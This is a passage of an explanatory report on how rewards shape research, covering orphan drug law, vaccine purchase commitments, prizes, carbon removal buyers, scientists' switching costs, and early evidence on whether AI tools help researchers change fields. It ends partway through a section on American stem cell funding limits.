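More trials help patients only if they lead to drugs that doctors use. In *Does Misery Love Company?*, Lichtenberg and Waldfogel (2009) compared prescribing for 479 conditions before the law and in 1997–1998. Before the law, about 45 percent of patients with relatively rare conditions received a prescription at a doctor's visit, compared with 62 percent of those with relatively common ones. The gap later narrowed from 17 percentage points to 14, but only because the figure for common conditions fell to 59 percent.

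Their better evidence compares conditions by the proportion of prescriptions that were for orphan drugs. Where it was higher, the share of patients who received any drug grew faster, and the share of deaths before age 55 fell faster. But the effect on deaths was small. Across all conditions, weighted by how common they were, the share of deaths before age 55 fell from 25.6 to 18.9 percent between 1979 and 1998. Average orphan drug use accounted for only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of that fall, although the effect was three or four times larger where patients used orphan drugs most.

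Scientific progress could explain part of this too. When researchers understand a disease better, companies find it easier to develop an orphan drug, and doctors may also get better at treating it in other ways. The share of deaths before 55 can also fall because more older people die of the disease, even if the death rate among younger people doesn't change.

### How much of the later growth came from the law?

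American regulators approved 274 orphan drugs from 2006 to 2015, against about ten in the decade before the law, a 27-fold rise. The earlier figure may be too low, however. *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States* cites an estimate that 58 drugs approved between 1967 and 1983 would have qualified as orphan drugs, or about three and a half a year. By that count, approvals rose roughly eightfold. Yin estimates that the law itself led to less than a doubling of trials, a far smaller increase than either of these.

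Bagley and colleagues offer several other explanations, including price. The median orphan drug cost nearly $100,000 a year in 2015, almost 20 times as much as the median non-orphan drug. Vertex earned $700 million in 2016 from Kalydeco, which treats a mutation found in only 4 to 5 percent of people with cystic fibrosis, itself a rare disease. At such prices, a company doesn't need 200,000 patients. In 2022, one in five of the 100 highest-revenue drugs in America was approved only for rare diseases, according to *US Spending on High-Revenue Rare Disease Drugs in 2022* (2025).

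Many newer orphan drugs are also biologics, which are expensive to copy. Rivals may not bother to copy one that has few patients, so the original company can keep its monopoly long after its legal protection ends. Biomarkers have also made it easier to identify small groups of patients whom a drug will help. Orphan designations stayed below 100 a year until scientists finished sequencing the human genome in 2003, and reached 476 in 2017. That timing fits an explanation based on scientific advances much better than one based on the 1983 law.

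Exclusivity probably explains little of the growth. The FDA has called it the incentive that companies seek most, but companies will naturally ask for free extra protection. *Market Exclusivity is not What Attracts Orphan Drug Investment, Research Finds* (Brennan, 2018) describes a study of drugs approved from 1985 to 2014. Exclusivity outlasted the patents on only a third of them and provided 17 percent of their total protection from competition. Bagley and colleagues report that the share of drugs it protected for longer than their patents fell from 50 percent in the first decade to 18 percent in the last. They warn that some of the newer patents may be weak, in which case exclusivity would matter more than it appears to.

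The law probably caused much of the jump in trials in the mid-1980s. The case that it caused most of the growth since 2003 is weaker, because high prices and better science would have made many of these drugs profitable anyway. Bagley and colleagues accept that companies would develop fewer orphan drugs without the law, but nobody has a good estimate of how many fewer.

### After Congress halved the tax credit

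Cutting the credit from 50 to 25 percent raised a company's own share of trial costs from 50 to 75 percent, before other tax deductions. In 2015, the biotechnology industry and a patient group estimated that the country would have had a third fewer orphan drugs without the credit, according to FDAnews' *House Tax Reform Bill Axes Orphan Drug Research Tax Credit*. Both had an interest in keeping the credit. Drug developers and policy scholars quoted in BioCentury's *Not so bad* expected the cut to make little difference because companies could still charge high prices.

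In a master's thesis, Yang (2022) found that the cut in the orphan drug tax credit was associated with fewer orphan drugs in development. This evidence is limited, but it is in the direction Yin's results would predict. Approvals haven't collapsed, and the FDA counted 28 new drugs and biologics for rare diseases in the year to November 2026. However, many of these would have been in development before the cut, so they are weak evidence about its effect.

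Congress has since increased the reward for bringing rare-disease drugs to market. The price negotiation law of 2022 exempted only drugs approved for a single rare disease, so a company could lose the exemption by showing that its drug also treated a second one. In July 2025 Congress extended the exemption to drugs for several rare diseases. It also delayed negotiation for drugs that first win approval for a rare disease and later for a common one. The change also protects some blockbusters, according to BioCentury's *Pitched as savior for small biotechs, Orphan Cures Act boosts big pharmas* (2025). A company whose drug could treat both kinds of disease now has a reason to seek approval for the rare one first, even if most of its patients will have the common one.

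## Do prizes and purchase promises create inventions or speed up ones already close?

The Orphan Drug Act rewards almost any drug for a rare disease, so companies can collect the reward for drugs they would have developed anyway. A prize or a purchase promise can be more specific, because the funder describes the product it wants and pays only if somebody delivers it. The best-studied purchase promise, $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines, helped companies expand their factories and probably got vaccines to millions of children sooner. There is little evidence that it caused anyone to invent a vaccine, but it was a weak test of whether such promises can, since the donors chose vaccines that companies had nearly finished.

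### The pneumococcal commitment

An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product is available, to buy or subsidise it if it meets a set standard. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed it in 2004 for diseases such as malaria, which mostly affect countries that can't pay much for a vaccine.

Poverty is part of the problem, but so is a government's ability to push the price down once a factory is built. Suppose a factory costs $200 million to build and each dose then costs $2 to make. Once the factory exists, a government can offer $2.10 a dose, and the company is better off accepting than leaving the factory idle. But at that price the company would have to sell two billion doses to recover the $200 million. A company that expects this will build a smaller factory, or none.

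In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization estimated at the time that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes how the donors set up the promise. All three researchers had helped design it.

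Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply 73 poor countries through Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines. They could charge no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, and each company earned a share of the $1.5 billion equal to the share of those doses it agreed to supply. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 percent, which entitled each to $225 million.

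Companies received this money as a top-up on the first doses they sold. Spread over all 300 million doses in a contract, it came to 75 cents a dose, which added about a fifth to the company's revenue at the capped price. The countries paid about 20 cents a dose, and Gavi covered most of the rest.

The donors had a good reason to tie the top-up to the size of the factory. If they had added $3 to the price of every dose until a $300 million fund ran out, a sole supplier would have collected the full $300 million whatever the size of its factory. It would have taken ten years at 10 million doses a year, or two years at 50 million.

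By 2020 the programme had three eligible vaccines, and more than 150 million children had received one. Kremer and colleagues estimate that this saved 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, each year of healthy life saved cost $83, which made the vaccines an excellent purchase. But these figures don't measure the effect of the promise, because many of these children might have received a vaccine without it.

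### Which vaccines were already on the way?

When the donors chose pneumococcus in 2006, the GSK and Pfizer vaccines were both in late-stage development, according to Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), the first of two outcome evaluations. An older version of the Pfizer vaccine, which suited rich countries better than poor ones, already had sales of nearly $2 billion a year. GSK had invested in a factory that would help it make the new vaccine for poor countries. Both companies finished at about the time they had expected before the donors' pledge, and the evaluators thought both would probably have continued without it.

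The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, is a better test because it was much earlier in development. Some forecasts had a third manufacturer entering the market in 2015 or 2016, but Serum's vaccine arrived in 2020, five years later than planned, according to the second evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). The evaluators found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research on new vaccines, and the manufacturers they interviewed did not say it had. Serum had also started investing before the commitment and received money from the Gates Foundation, a push incentive that may have contributed more than the commitment did.

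One company, Panacea Biotec (also in India), did tell the first evaluators that it had made its pneumococcal vaccine a priority because of the promise. By 2015 it had completed only the first stage of trials in children.

Pneumococcal vaccines may be an unusually hard case. To make a vaccine against ten strains, a manufacturer must produce ten different sugars and attach each to a protein. The first candidate from Merck, one of the world's largest vaccine companies, failed in mid-stage trials. The 73 countries also make up only about 10 percent of the world market by value, so companies had bigger reasons than the commitment to develop a vaccine or give up on one. About 14 manufacturers had pneumococcal programmes in 2015. The commitment may have kept some of them interested by showing that poor countries would buy, but this effect is hard to separate from the attraction of richer markets.

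The promise had a clearer effect on packaging. GSK and Pfizer both developed four-dose vials, which required them to reformulate the vaccines and run new clinical studies. The vials are a modest invention, but they take up less space in a clinic's refrigerator, which is useful in countries where refrigerated storage is scarce.

### Bigger factories and a faster rollout

Supply to the 73 countries grew from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017. GSK and Pfizer together spent about $500 million on capacity, although they had planned at least some of this spending before the commitment began. Both told Boston Consulting Group that the supply contracts influenced their decision to expand further for poor countries. The contracts probably had some effect, since a company with a guaranteed share of the fund takes less risk when it builds capacity.

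Supply still fell short at first, by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in an estimated 23 countries. Companies had technical trouble expanding production, but the programme's design also contributed. UNICEF, which buys the vaccines, held back some contracts to leave room for a third manufacturer, and the two existing ones said they couldn't justify building more capacity than their contracts required.

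Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine's rollout with that of rotavirus vaccine, which protects children from severe diarrhoea and which Gavi supported over roughly the same period without an advance market commitment. In Gavi countries, pneumococcal vaccine coverage caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. At the slower rate, 67 million of the about 143 million children immunised against pneumococcus by 2018 would not have been. If lives saved fell in the same proportion, the promise would account for a little over 300,000 of the 700,000 lives saved.

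That is probably an upper estimate, because the two vaccines had different histories. An earlier rotavirus vaccine had caused a rare but serious bowel problem, and until 2009 the World Health Organization restricted the ages at which children could receive the newer ones. Rotavirus vaccine also had worse shortages, which may have resulted from the lack of a commitment or from problems particular to its manufacturers. But most children needed only two doses of rotavirus vaccine rather than three, which should have made it easier to deliver.

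The second evaluation used other vaccines as comparisons too, and the pneumococcal vaccine spread faster than all of them. But Gavi had decided to offer the vaccine before the commitment existed, and demand might have been high anyway because the disease kills so many children. Officials in the countries that adopted the vaccine mostly knew little about the commitment. If the commitment sped up adoption, it probably did so by increasing supply and lowering the price Gavi paid.

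The effect on prices disappointed people who had hoped for more competition. The price fell from $3.50 to $2.90 over the first decade, and Serum reportedly planned to charge $2. The MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of Médecins Sans Frontières, credits the commitment with increasing supply but concludes that it did not meet all its objectives.

### Why a distant product needs a different contract

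The donors considered six diseases, including malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. They chose pneumococcus partly because success was likely and would come quickly. They were therefore mostly paying for production, and a contract to pay for invention would have to be designed differently.

The reward has to cover the chance of failure. If finishing a vaccine costs $500 million and has an 80 percent chance of success, a company needs to expect about $625 million from a successful one to break even. If the vaccine is only an idea with a 10 percent chance, it needs $5 billion. (Both figures ignore the years it spends waiting for the money, which make the distant vaccine look even worse.)

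Competition is also a bigger problem for distant products. GSK and Pfizer could share a fund because each had nearly finished its research. A company deciding whether to start work on a malaria vaccine has to worry that a rival will introduce its own a year later and take half the money. Kremer and Glennerster therefore wanted to concentrate the reward on one supplier and rely on the price cap to keep it from overcharging. The pneumococcal donors preferred several suppliers, which protects countries if one factory fails but reduces the reward for being first.

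A product that is far from completion is harder to describe in advance. A vaccine could meet every technical requirement and still be unwanted. Kremer and colleagues give the example of a malaria vaccine that arrives after scientists have used genetic modification to wipe out the mosquitoes. Requiring countries to pay a small part of the price protects the donors, who owe nothing if no country orders the vaccine. For a nearly finished product, such as the pneumococcal vaccine, this protection matters less and the co-payment may only delay adoption.

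When a product is close to ready, the funder can read the trial results but doesn't know what a dose costs to make, so it may pay too much. Both companies kept supplying the vaccine at $2.90, which suggests that at least one would have accepted less than $3.50 from the start. But offering too little can be a much worse mistake. Kremer and colleagues calculate that if donors could otherwise save a year of healthy life for $500, offering $2 instead of $3.50 would have been worthwhile only if the risk of the companies refusing was below 5.4 percent.

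Kremer and colleagues think that commitments for distant products could do more good overall, but that politics favours products that are nearly ready. A company with a nearly finished vaccine has a strong reason to lobby for a commitment, and a politician has little reason to fight for a product that may appear after she leaves office. Kremer and colleagues suggest announcing several commitments together, so that quick successes help maintain support for the slower ones.

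### Medals and money

Historical prizes offer better evidence that a reward can increase invention. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, studied the cash and medals that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered for new farm technology at annual competitions between 1839 and 1939.

Prizes attracted many more entries, but this doesn't prove that anyone invented more, since an engineer may have entered a plough he already sold. Brunt and colleagues also found that prizes raised the quality of patents in the same technologies at the time of the competitions. They could not explain this increase by inventors moving from other work.

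For part of the period, the society chose its prize categories by a strict rotation, regardless of which machines were fashionable. The prizes' effect on patents was particularly clear under this system, which greatly weakens the objection that the society may have offered prizes for technologies that were already improving quickly.

Medals from the country's leading agricultural society seem to have encouraged more invention than its cash prizes did. Inventors could still have been motivated by money, since a medal was good advertising and could sell a lot of ploughs.

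Moser and Nicholas (2013), in *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, studied awards that carried no cash. Judges at the 1851 Crystal Palace exhibition in London gave medals to some of the technologies on display. Moser and Nicholas found that later American patenting increased more in the technologies that won medals than in others on display, which they attribute to publicity. The medals went to inventions that already existed, so they couldn't have caused those inventions, but they could show other people which technologies to work on next.

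The judges may also have been good at spotting promising technologies, in which case patents would have risen without the medals. The English farm prizes are stronger evidence on this point because of the rotation scheme. Both studies concern mechanical inventions that a person could often build in a workshop. A medal would do much less for a company that needs hundreds of millions of dollars to test a vaccine.

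### The response to COVID-19

In 2020, governments both paid for vaccine trials and factories (push) and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work (pull).

Agarwal and Gaule (2022), in *What Drives Innovation?*, compared the amount of research on COVID-19 with what its market size would predict. Across other deadly diseases, they found that the elasticity of research with respect to market size was about one half, within the range that studies of ordinary drug markets suggest. COVID-19 attracted 4 to 26 times as much research as this elasticity implies. Their earlier estimate, in an Economics Observatory article, was 7 to 20 times.

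Expected sales can't easily explain even a fourfold excess. At an elasticity of one half, that would require a market 16 times the estimated size.

Public institutions probably explain part of the difference, since hospitals, universities and other public bodies ran 70 percent of the COVID-19 trials and were not mainly trying to sell a drug. Agarwal and Gaule also suggest that a new disease attracts more research because the easy ideas are still untried and no competing drug is on the market. Altruism and reputation may have mattered as well, which would fit the evidence on medals. Nobody has worked out how much each of these factors, or the purchase promises, contributed.

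Very little of this research replaced work on other diseases. Agarwal and Gaule report that the number of clinical trials started worldwide rose by 38 percent in 2020, while trials for other diseases fell by less than 2 percent. Counting trials can exaggerate the increase, because a small hospital study counts as much as a vaccine trial with tens of thousands of volunteers. Still, the increase shows that medical research can expand very quickly when governments and scientists treat a disease as an emergency.

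The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines also depended on mRNA technology that scientists had been developing for decades before the pandemic. Money let companies overlap the stages of testing and build factories before they had results, which saved years. It's much less clear that the same money could have produced a vaccine in a year without the earlier work.

### Promises to buy carbon removal

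Carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it, is closer to the distant products that Kremer and Glennerster had in mind. Few people have a commercial reason to buy it, and in 2022 many methods had no commercial suppliers. That year a group of companies launched Frontier, an advance market commitment to buy $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030. Its buyers, who now include Stripe, Google and Shopify, added $915 million in June 2026, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026).

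Frontier uses different contracts for close and distant products. A company that is ready to expand can get a contract worth about $10 million to $50 million, paid on delivery. A company with an early-stage method gets about $250,000 to $1.5 million, mostly in advance, so its contract is in effect a push incentive.

According to Frontier's *Progress*, Frontier had contracted for 1.84 million tons by October 2026 at a total cost of $679 million, or about $370 a ton, and suppliers had delivered 5 percent of that (91,837 tons). Many deliveries were not yet due, but Frontier (2026) told its buyers in a letter that some companies were late or fell short because their equipment broke down or because they were waiting for somewhere to store the carbon dioxide. Frontier also reported in the letter that suppliers had started building enough capacity in 2025 to remove another 1.4 million tons a year.

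The figures below, from *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026), cover all buyers and show which methods the money has helped so far. "Verified" means a registry has issued credits for the removal.

| Method | Tonnes contracted in 2025 | Tonnes verified in 2025 | Average price per tonne, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning plant material for energy and capturing the carbon dioxide | 20.8 million | 363,000 | $245, $364 |
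| Biochar (charcoal added to soil) | 3.0 million | 794,000 | $132, $136 |
| Spreading crushed rock that absorbs carbon dioxide | 198,000 | 20,000 | $303, $407 |
| Direct air capture (machines that filter the air) | 238,000 | 848 | $315, $593 |
| All newer methods | 30.2 million | 1.25 million | – |

Biochar supplied almost two thirds of the verified removal, and people have known how to make charcoal for thousands of years. Direct air capture, which needs much more invention, supplied less than 0.1%, and slightly less than it had in 2024. Prices haven't fallen either, although the averages come from a few public contracts and may reflect a different mix of projects each year. So far the promises have mostly paid for methods that were already close, as they did with vaccines, but four years is too short to judge the harder ones.

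The promises seem to have attracted new companies. Frontier counts hundreds of carbon removal companies today, compared with a dozen or so in 2022, and one of its later funding rounds drew more than seven times as many applications as its first, according to Latitude Media. By the end of 2024, it had been the first customer of 26 of the 33 companies it had bought from in advance. These are Frontier's own figures, and applying is much easier than building a working plant. Frontier's influence is also difficult to separate from that of Microsoft, which contracted for 82 percent of all tonnes from the newer methods in 2024 and 2025.

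Depending so heavily on one voluntary buyer is risky. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Microsoft employees told some developers the company was pausing new purchases. Microsoft replied that its programme had not ended. Its existing contracts are still valid, but a start-up that had planned a plant hoping for a future Microsoft contract had no promise to rely on. The pneumococcal donors avoided this problem by making their pledge legally binding before companies built their factories.

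Governments have begun to add some demand. In November 2026 Canada approved 19 domestic projects from which it can buy (Ranevska, 2026, *Canada Launches Landmark Carbon Removal Procurement, Listing 19 Approved Suppliers*). In December a European buyers' club announced more than €120 million of purchases from 13 projects, though some of these are only planned (European Commission, 2026, *Commission mobilises first coalition of corporate buyers to invest over €120 million*). Frontier intends to concentrate its new money on 10 to 15 larger contracts with companies ready to build at commercial scale. It will still fund some early ideas, but its second commitment looks more like the pneumococcal commitment than its first did.

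## How much does it cost to move scientists to a different subject?

Much of the extra research described so far came from people who already worked on related subjects. Inventors already working on clean energy did most of the extra research prompted by higher gas prices, and vaccine makers tested candidates they had shelved. Moving scientists to a subject they don't already study costs much more. In American medical research, getting a scientist to switch to even a fairly similar subject takes about four times the grant money they could otherwise expect.

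### Calls for proposals on set topics

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, awards most of its grants through open competitions in which scientists can propose almost anything related to health. It also reserves money for specific topics and calls for proposals on them. One call was for new technologies for studying the microbes that live in the human body. Another, issued after the Zika outbreak of 2016 and 2017, was for ways to counter a range of infections, including Zika.

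*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. If switching subjects cost nothing, scientists would enter any call that offered better terms until the extra competition cancelled out the advantage. But *The Economics of Science* (Myers 2024) reports that awards under the calls were about 9 percent larger than open grants in the same research area and year, and that applicants also had a better chance of winning. This remaining advantage gives an idea of what switching costs.

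To measure how far each scientist would have to move, Myers compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier publications. In a simplified form, the similarity between two documents a and b is

similarity(a, b) = sum over topics of (λ_a × λ_b) / f

where λ_a and λ_b show how heavily each document uses a topic, and f is how common the topic is in general. Rare topics therefore count for more. If two documents share a topic found in one article in 10,000, it adds 100 times as much to their score as an equally prominent topic found in one article in 100.

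He then examined more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call. On average, the chance that the scientist applied was about 5.5 in 10,000. In one version of his model, a call that was one standard deviation more similar to a scientist's past work raised that chance by 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. The model also adjusts for expected competition, because scientists know that a call offering a lot of money will attract rivals. Without that adjustment, the estimated effect of money falls to 2.4 in 10,000.

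Most scientists seem to apply only when a call closely matches the work they already do. Being in the top 1 percent for similarity to the call raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

### How far does four times the money go?

Myers estimates that a scientist would need a fourfold increase in expected grant money to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their existing work. He uses real publications to illustrate what a scientist's next project would look like at different levels of similarity.

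| Next project | Vaccine researcher | Economist |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Trial of a Zika vaccine in monkeys | How a drug company's size affects its research |
| One standard deviation closer than average | Trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys | Why larger drug companies have an advantage in research |
| Average | Trial of a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV | How experience and alliances affect drug development |
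| One standard deviation further than average | New method for tracking genetic changes in viruses | How Medicare's drug coverage affected research |

The fourfold increase would persuade the vaccine researcher to work on the relative of HIV instead of dengue. This change of subject would look small to an outsider, because both projects test vaccines in monkeys.

Expected money is the amount on offer multiplied by the chance of winning it. A scientist with a 20 percent chance of winning $400,000 a year can expect $80,000. The NIH could raise that to $320,000 by offering $1.6 million a year at the same odds, or by raising the chance of winning to 80 percent. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year. In his 2024 lecture, Myers gives the elasticity as about 0.1, so 10 percent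 more expected money changes the similarity of a scientist's work by about 1 percent.

These estimates could be too high if the NIH chose topics that scientists already disliked. Its staff told Myers that they use calls to fill gaps in the research they fund, and scientists may have avoided some of those topics because they looked unpromising. In that case, part of the advantage on the calls compensated scientists for working on an unpromising topic rather than for switching. Requests from Congress may bias the estimates downward, since they tend to favour diseases where the science is promising.

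Myers also cautions that the results apply to calls on the scale the NIH used at the time. If the agency moved half its budget into such calls, open grants would become harder to win, and scientists might switch subjects for less money.

### Are targeted grants worth the extra cost?

Myers found that targeted grants might still more than repay their extra cost because more productive scientists applied for them. Applicants to both kinds of competition had already published an average of about 17 papers as first or last author. After the funding decision, those who had entered a targeted competition published about ten more, and the others about nine.

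The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that switching is expensive. When Myers measured quality by the standing of the journals, he couldn't clearly distinguish the effects of the two kinds of grant, and a count of papers doesn't show whether anyone found them useful. But he found that winners continued in their new direction, which suggests that a funder doesn't have to keep paying the full cost of the switch.

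It's harder to know how much of the targeted research would have happened anyway. A scientist who wins money from a targeted call may already have been planning the project, and might have won an open grant for it. *Experimentation at NIH* (Myers 2023) lists this among the questions the NIH could answer with experiments.

Giving scientists more money without setting a topic seems to do little to change what they work on. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at large American research universities how they would use a hypothetical grant of random size and length. Professors offered larger grants were more likely to expand their current projects, while those offered smaller ones were more likely to try less related work. But a realistic change in a grant's size or length altered the share choosing a particular strategy by only one or two percentage points.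 Professors may not do what they predict, but their answers suggest that grant design mainly influences who applies.

### What a scientist gives up

A switching cost is what a researcher gives up by moving to a different subject. Part of it is equipment, and Myers notes that a single laboratory instrument often costs more than $100,000. Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid career pivot* describes how scientists also lose some of the value of their knowledge, their reputation, and their students and colleagues. Some people also like their subject, and might refuse to leave it even if somebody paid for everything else. The Simons Foundation has offered a fellowship since 2022 to help scientists change fields.

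Established scientists can make it harder for others to enter their field. *Toward a more scientific science* (2018) reports that after a field's leading scientist died, outsiders published more in that field, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Some capable people had apparently stayed away while the leader was alive, and a larger grant might not have been enough to bring them in.

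Students choosing a first field have much less to lose than established scientists, because they own no equipment and have to learn a subject anyway. This probably makes slow changes cheaper than quick ones. If scientists work for about 30 years and retire at a steady rate, about a third of them will leave over a decade, and a funder could attract their replacements to a different subject without asking anybody to switch. The newcomers would still need teachers, so a few established scientists would have to move first.

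Scientists rushed into COVID-19 research in 2020, but expected sales explain only a fraction of that response, so the shift isn't good evidence that money alone can move scientists quickly.

### Money for one disease, patents for another

Even when a grant goes to the intended research, companies may use the results for something else. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues studied how NIH grants affected patents by drug and biotechnology companies between 1980 and 2012 (*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, 2015; final version 2019).

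The study used a quirk in the NIH's rules, because simply comparing well-funded research areas with poorly funded ones could mislead. The NIH may put more money into areas where companies were about to make progress anyway. Committees of scientists rank applications within each scientific field. The NIH's institutes, most of which cover a disease or part of the body, then fund the best-ranked ones until their money runs out. Suppose two applications each rank just inside the top 15 percent of their fields. One goes to an institute that can afford the top 16 percent, and the other to an institute that can afford only the top 14 percent. Only the first gets a grant, although scientists judged them about equally good.

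Azoulay and colleagues found that an additional $10 million for a research area led to 2.3 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. About half of these patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address, so an additional $10 million for cancer research would lead to only a little over one more cancer patent.

Government energy grants have similar spillovers. In his 2024 lecture, Myers describes a small company that received US government money to monitor contaminated ground and later supplied companies that store heat underground. He and Lauren Lanahan found in 2022 that such spillovers were large and that citations alone gave a very misleading picture of them.

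Grants for one disease also don't seem to reduce company research on others. Myers reports that Azoulay and colleagues found patenting increased both in the funded areas and in the other areas where the same companies worked. Funding one subject is therefore a poor way to reduce research on another.

### When subsidies raise scientists' pay

A subsidy can produce little research if nobody is available to do it. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending goes on salaries. Training a scientist takes years, so when the government suddenly funds more research, employers compete for the same people and their pay rises.

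Goolsbee estimated that ignoring these pay rises could make research policy look 30 to 50 percent more effective than it is. If a policy increased research spending by 10 percent, the amount of research would rise by about 7 or 8 percent. Companies without government money also have to pay their scientists more, so they can afford less research.

American defence spending raised pay for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*. Civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not benefit. If civil engineers could easily have become aeronautical engineers, enough would have switched to raise pay in civil engineering too. That didn't happen, which fits Myers's finding that changing subjects is expensive.

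Goolsbee's argument that public money displaces private research seems to conflict with the NIH results. ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) also cites a review by Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson, who knew of no systematic quantitative study in the life sciences that found a negative effect of public science. Public funding can raise scientists' salaries and still give companies new ideas to develop, which may be worth more to them than the higher salaries cost. This seems more likely in medicine, where scientists publish most of their results, than in military research, where they often can't.

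Research tax credits raise the same problem. A general credit reduces a company's tax bill according to how much it spends on research, whatever the subject. Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen found in 2002 that a 10 percent fall in the cost of research increased spending on it by about 1 percent at first and nearly 10 percent in the long run. A shortage of researchers could explain the delay, because training more takes time, but so could the time companies need to plan projects.

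Some of that extra spending probably goes on higher pay. Boris Lokshin and Pierre Mohnen found in 2013 that a Dutch tax credit raised the wages of research workers. But a later study by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that more generous tax relief in Britain led companies to file more patents, which higher salaries alone wouldn't do.

General credits therefore seem to increase the amount of research but let companies choose its direction. A carmaker can claim one for a better petrol engine as easily as for a battery. A targeted credit, such as the one for rare-disease drugs, can change the mix, but if it doesn't cover the cost of switching, it will mostly reward companies already doing the work. It can also raise pay in the chosen field, since few people from other fields are ready to join it.

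### Have AI tools made switching cheaper?

AI tools such as ChatGPT can explain unfamiliar terms, find papers and write code, so they could make it easier to learn a new field. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) covers 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedical fields. In 2025, 35.5 percent of them published in a field new to them, up from 30.4 percent in 2022. If the trend before 2023 had continued, the 2025 figure would have been about 29 percent.

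Established scientists changed direction more than before, while junior ones did not. That would make sense if AI had made switching easier, since established scientists have more to lose by moving. But the average change of direction was small. Measured by how much a paper's references differed from those in its author's recent papers, it rose from 0.226 in 2022 to 0.242 in 2025, and it had already been 0.236 in 2011.

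The study also can't show that AI caused the change. Scientists whose papers showed the most signs of AI-assisted writing had been more willing to explore new fields even before ChatGPT appeared. The gap then widened, so AI may have helped people who already liked to change fields.

Newcomers to a field often rely on co-authors who know it, and AI may be replacing some of that help. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, examined 117,211 papers and found that fewer people shared each research task after ChatGPT's release than earlier trends would predict. They also discuss a theory in which AI opens some tasks to outsiders and closes others. For example, AI might let a social scientist with little technical training analyse data, but in theoretical physics it might be most useful to people who are already experts.

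Other evidence points to less change. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that many established trends in research and collaboration continued after 2022. James Evans and colleagues found that AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas, according to FQxI's *Risky Business*. AI could have both effects if it helps scientists enter fields that are new to them but already popular.

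None of these studies measures what it costs to move a scientist, so they can't show whether Myers's fourfold figure has fallen. AI tools may make a subject quicker to learn, but a biologist who moves into materials chemistry still has to find a laboratory with the right equipment and persuade a funder that she can do the work.

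## What happens when research is defunded, restricted or made legally risky?

Most of the evidence so far concerns increases in rewards, such as a larger market for a drug or a new subsidy. Discouraging research on a subject requires taking rewards away, and a loss may not reduce research by as much as an equal gain would increase it. Although one funder can create a reward on its own, it can't stop others from paying for work it has dropped.

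In a few of the earlier examples, the rewards for research shrank. Cheap gas reduced clean-energy invention, and drug trials fell for diseases that lost their orphan status, but American drug price negotiation has had no clear effect on total research spending so far. Governments and courts have also made some kinds of research harder to fund, or the resulting products riskier to sell. The effects range from a few years' dip in American stem cell research to a fall of about a third in medical implant patents, which took more than a decade to recover.

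### American stem cell research after 2001

In 1998 James Thomson and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Their method destroyed an embryo, and in August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that scientists keep growing in the laboratory. Scientists could still use newer lines with private or state money, but they had to keep that work physically separate from federally funded work. The approved lines were often a poor substitute, because mouse cells had contaminated most of them.

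Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by comparing papers that cited 16 early articles on these cells with papers that cited early work on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Americans had also pioneered RNA interference, in 1998, but the policy didn't affect it. Suppose American and foreign scientists each publish 100 papers a year on each subject. A few years later, every count has doubled to 200 except the American count for stem cells, which is still 100. American stem cell research is then 50 percent below the 200 papers that the comparison predicts.

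By this measure, American output was 59 percent too low in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent too low on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007, the gap was no longer statistically clear. Output was also 51 percent too low in 2001, which is odd because most of that year's papers must have been under way before August. Furman and colleagues think the 2000 presidential election had already made scientists unsure whether funding would come. Alternatively, something besides the funding rules may have been holding Americans back.

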